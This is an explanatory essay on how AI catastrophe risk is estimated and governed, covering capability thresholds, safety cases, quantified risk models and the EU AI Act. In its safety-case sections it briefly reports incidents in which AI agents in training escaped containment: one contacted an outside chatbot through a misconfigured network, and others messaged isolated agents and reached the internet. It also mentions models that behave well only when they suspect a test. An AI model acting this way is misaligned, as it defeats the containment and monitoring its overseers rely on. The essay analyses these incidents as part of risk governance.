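The *International AI Safety Report*, which about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio write for some thirty governments, gives no probability that people will lose control of AI. Its first edition, from January 2025, explained that experts disagree. Some thought a loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and some thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This summary doesn't tell a minister which experts have the better reasons. Bengio himself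 called in 2023 for detailed, quantified scenarios of how advanced AI could go wrong, a call cited in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025).

A 2022 US law required an assessment of global catastrophic risks, and RAND published one in 2024 that covered AI alongside asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, pandemics and severe climate change. RAND treated AI largely as something that could make the other dangers worse, which makes it awkward to give AI a separate probability. If terrorists use AI to start a pandemic, the event belongs under both AI and pandemics, and anyone who adds the two risks together will count it twice.

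Britain's National Risk Register comes closer to giving numbers. Touzet and colleagues call its method semi-quantitative because officials place each danger on a grid of likelihood and impact bands. The lowest likelihood band is below 0.2% and the highest is above 25%, over five years for accidents and natural disasters. The 2023 edition left AI off the grid, more because of the kind of danger it poses than because officials didn't know the odds. It classed AI, like climate change, as a chronic risk, meaning one that does its damage gradually instead of in a single emergency.

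Probability bands would suit many people who accept only a range. If the risk is spread evenly, a 10% chance of extinction within a decade is about 5% over five years, so it would fall at the bottom of the 5–25% band. Officials wouldn't have to argue about whether 6% was better than 7%. But the lowest band includes both one in 600 and one in a million. Grouping them together does little harm for a local flood, but for extinction the difference could decide whether an expensive precaution is worthwhile.

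### A gauge with no mark on it

AI companies try to use capability thresholds instead of estimating one overall probability of catastrophe. They test what a model can do, and an ability above a set level triggers a safeguard. Similarly, some bridges close to lorries when the wind passes a certain speed, so the person on duty reads a gauge and doesn't have to estimate the chance that a lorry will blow over. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies with capability thresholds, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company won't release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards while it is still in development.

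Capability thresholds let people who disagree widely about the probability of AI catastrophe agree on a rule. But whoever sets a threshold still has to consider how likely models that reach it are to cause harm. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of rare experts, whose scarcity Anthropic considers the main limit on developing new weapons. If the main limit is something else, such as skilled laboratory work, a model that reaches CB-2 would increase the danger less than Anthropic supposes, and one that could teach laboratory skills might increase it a lot without reaching CB-2.

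In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results. People used the model on two demanding research tasks, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for submissions made with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also cited research that was only loosely relevant and overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work.

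Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but wants to know what higher score would have changed it. His complaint is a good one, because a feasibility score of 3 is low, but without a stated threshold nobody outside the company can tell whether a 5 would have been enough to change the decision. He is also not convinced that tests like these will catch a sudden jump in ability before it happens. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that the decision on the preceding model depended mostly on people trying to get dangerous help from it and finding that its judgement fell short. That is probably the best evidence available, but it is more an expert opinion than a measurement, and Anthropic held that opinion "with some uncertainty".

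Anthropic adds safeguards without waiting to be certain they are needed. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic also added protections against new weapons to an earlier version, even though it thought that model fell short of the CB-2 threshold. The essay proposes warning levels between thresholds to guide the decisions companies already make there. Protections at that stage make sense if a company thinks its tests may have missed something and the harm would be enormous.

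OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company has treated models as past a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had reached it. In August 2026, after early evidence that its Astra model "may meet" the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It also paused some training for two weeks.

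Nobody can rule anything out completely, so applying the rule requires deciding how small a chance is small enough. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and your test would detect the ability nine times out of ten and never gives false alarms. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 2.4% (0.02 ÷ 0.82). Whether 2.4% counts as "ruled out" depends on what the ability could do. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from MIRI, a research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, argues that the companies claim more confidence than they can have. Both the 20% and the nine in ten would be hard to defend, so the criticism has some force.

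Likelihood also affects what companies choose to test. OpenAI gives biological tests priority because biological weapons could do more harm, and it partly sets aside nuclear weapons because a builder would need fissile material, special equipment and classified knowledge. These obstacles are good reasons to think AI is unlikely to help anyone build a nuclear bomb, but a company that refused to judge likelihood at all couldn't use them.

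### Arguing that a system is safe enough

After a test raises a concern, someone still has to decide whether the safeguards are sufficient. In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, a company often has to write a safety case arguing that they are. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. An argument that a model is safe for answering customers' questions therefore doesn't cover the same model when it is running a company's computers. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition that requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case". The developer usually writes the safety case before a major decision, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide.

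OpenAI has adopted safety cases as a goal, which its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls "an aspirational north star". It acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or reactors would be hard, because new behaviour emerges at each level of ability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. It requires a model and its safeguards to pass a safety review before the model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

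OpenAI doesn't think researchers can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during training, so it isolates and monitors the model. A safety case for this might claim that a model in training can't do serious damage outside the company. OpenAI would then have to show that barriers keep the model off the internet, that monitoring would detect an escape, and that staff would stop the model in time. It has some evidence for this. It has its strongest models continually try to break the barriers, and a central control system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

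On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in training exploited a badly configured part of the network to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person started investigating three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. A 35-second shutdown would help little if people needed hours to order it, so the whole safety argument matters more than its strongest part. Finding this weakness doesn't require a probability, which is an advantage for people who distrust such numbers.

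Deciding that a system is safe enough still requires some judgment of likelihood. *Safety Cases* (2024) defines a safety case as a rationale that a system is "unlikely" to cause significant harm. OpenAI says it considers the "scale and probability of harm" when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. A reviewer who thought the evidence didn't support any probability judgment, even a rough one, could check the logic of a safety case but couldn't accept its conclusion.

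Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has the structure of a safety case and states most of its likelihoods in words. One of its main claims is that Anthropic's models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic supports this with four narrower claims, based on its earlier models, its training experiments, the way it trained these models and its tests of them. It calls such misalignment "unlikely" in two of these claims and "somewhat unlikely" in the other two.

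Whether the four kinds of evidence together justify "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose you start at 50%, and each kind alone would lower that to 20%. If they are independent, together they lower it to about 0.4%. If they all have the same flaw, for example because a misaligned model would behave well whenever it suspected a test, the estimate should stay near 20%. The phrase "very unlikely" doesn't specify which case is assumed, though the two estimates differ by a factor of about fifty.

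Anthropic also claims that its "[t]hreat modeling is sufficient", which presumably means that it has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. The argument deals with unawareness in this one claim. Stating the claim is better than leaving it out, because critics can then challenge it, but the evidence for it must be much weaker than the evidence from testing a model.

### The case for putting numbers in

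Touzet and colleagues think that neither thresholds nor safety cases are enough. They argue that a model's ability is a source of risk, and that its test score should be an input to a calculation of harm. Safety cases don't try to cover all the scenarios or to estimate how likely and how severe each would be. Touzet and colleagues want companies to build risk models that trace scenarios step by step from the source of danger to the harm, with estimates for each step.

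Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 groups a year would try to carry out a biological attack, 10% of them would turn to a certain AI model for help, 5% of those would get past its safeguards, and 2% of those would succeed. The expected number of successful attacks with the model's help is 20 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.002 a year, which is one every 500 years. The calculation is useful even when the figures are rough. It shows that the risk would halve if a safeguard halved the 5% or if half as many groups tried, and that a capability test addresses only the last step, whether groups that get past the safeguards succeed.

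Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is accurate only if each estimate takes the earlier steps into account, and Touzet and colleagues complain that published work on AI tends to neglect this. The groups that can get past the safeguards are probably also better at making weapons. If 10% of them would succeed, instead of 2%, the model contributes to an attack once a century. Safeguards can also fail together. In July 2026, OpenAI models that broke out of a test used the same internal software service to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other and to reach the internet. Multiplying the chances of those two failures as if they were independent would have given far too small a number.

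The five industries that Touzet and colleagues studied (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines) all combine firm guarantees against the worst events with probabilities for the rest. AI developers can't offer such guarantees, because they don't design a model's inner workings piece by piece as engineers design a reactor. Touzet and colleagues therefore want research into provably safe AI. Meanwhile, they suggest that developers could build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with a level of risk that society has agreed to tolerate.

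People who think no number is warranted will object that a chain of guesses is still a guess, and they are partly right. Developers can measure how often attackers get past a safeguard, but nobody has good data on how many groups would attempt an attack, and there is even less evidence about loss of control. Touzet and colleagues accept that quantification isn't always feasible. Where it is, readers can see which step people disagree about, which they can't do with a bare p(doom) of 10%.

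OpenAI says in its governance framework that it estimates "the severity and probability of harm" for cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It keeps these estimates private, and the risk tiers it publishes describe in words what a model can do.

### Rating the knowledge behind a number

When a risk model mixes measurements and guesses, readers need to know which are which. The Norwegian risk scientist Terje Aven recommends reporting each estimate together with the strength of the knowledge behind it. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe how to do this in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*. An assessor gives a probability or a range and can compare it with something familiar. A range of 25% to 50%, for example, runs from the chance of tossing two heads in a row to the chance of tossing one. The assessor then describes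 the data, methods and assumptions, and rates the knowledge as strong, moderate or weak.

Under criteria that Aven and Roger Flage proposed in 2009, knowledge is weak if the data are scarce or unreliable, the assumptions are crude, the experts disagree, or nobody understands the process well. The knowledge behind a p(doom) would meet several of these conditions, though one would be enough. The criteria put Keynes's idea of weight into a form that officials can use. Officials only have to choose among three rough grades, so they avoid the difficulty Keynes had with comparing two bodies of evidence exactly.

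A "weak" rating means that little is known, not that the assessor did a bad job. Wilson and colleagues point out that a careful assessment with little data can be better than a careless one with plenty. The rating also helps officials decide where to fund more research, since new evidence is more likely to change an estimate based on weak knowledge.

A rating of the knowledge behind an estimate doesn't show how much caution by a government is justified when that knowledge is weak. If every estimate of AI catastrophe gets the same grade, the rating can't help anyone choose between them either. It is more useful for comparing narrower dangers. For example, OpenAI calls most of its tiers for loss of control "exploratory", which is close to rating the knowledge behind them as weak, and says nothing similar about its tiers for cyberattacks.

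Assessors often leave out even simpler information. Wilson and colleagues examined 21 common measures of fairness in AI hiring tools and found that only one could express uncertainty as a probability. Three-quarters of the time, researchers reported results without estimating how much they might vary. Hiring tools produce plenty of data, so a lack of evidence can't be the main reason for these omissions.

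### What the EU means by "probability"

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A company that sells a high-risk system in the EU has to assess the system's risks and reduce them to an acceptable level. It therefore has to judge how likely those harms are, regardless of its chief executive's views on the overall probability of AI catastrophe.

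The EU AI Act doesn't explain how to calculate a probability of harm, and Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, found no official method in the European Commission's original impact assessment or its later guidelines. The word "probability" is also ambiguous until someone specifies the event. Suppose a system for screening job applications wrongly harms one applicant in 10,000. The probability that it harms a particular applicant is 0.01%, but if 100,000 people apply in a year, the probability that it harms at least one of them is over 99.99%.

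"Combination" is ambiguous too. Suppose one system has a 50% chance of causing 2 units of harm and another has a 0.1% chance of causing 1,000. Multiplying probability by severity gives 1 unit for both, so they rank equally. Gasiola and colleagues think the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which the second system would presumably get more attention. That approach suits people who can judge the severity of a catastrophe much better than its likelihood. But it needs a minimum likelihood, or a far-fetched end-of-the-world scenario would outrank every ordinary harm.

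These choices matter because companies make many of them. The Act treats AI systems in certain areas as high-risk, but a company can exempt its own system if it judges that the system poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose whichever measurement method puts their systems in a lower category. The firm with the hiring tool would prefer 0.01%. Regulators could prevent much of this by specifying the event and the period themselves, which they can do without knowing the probability.
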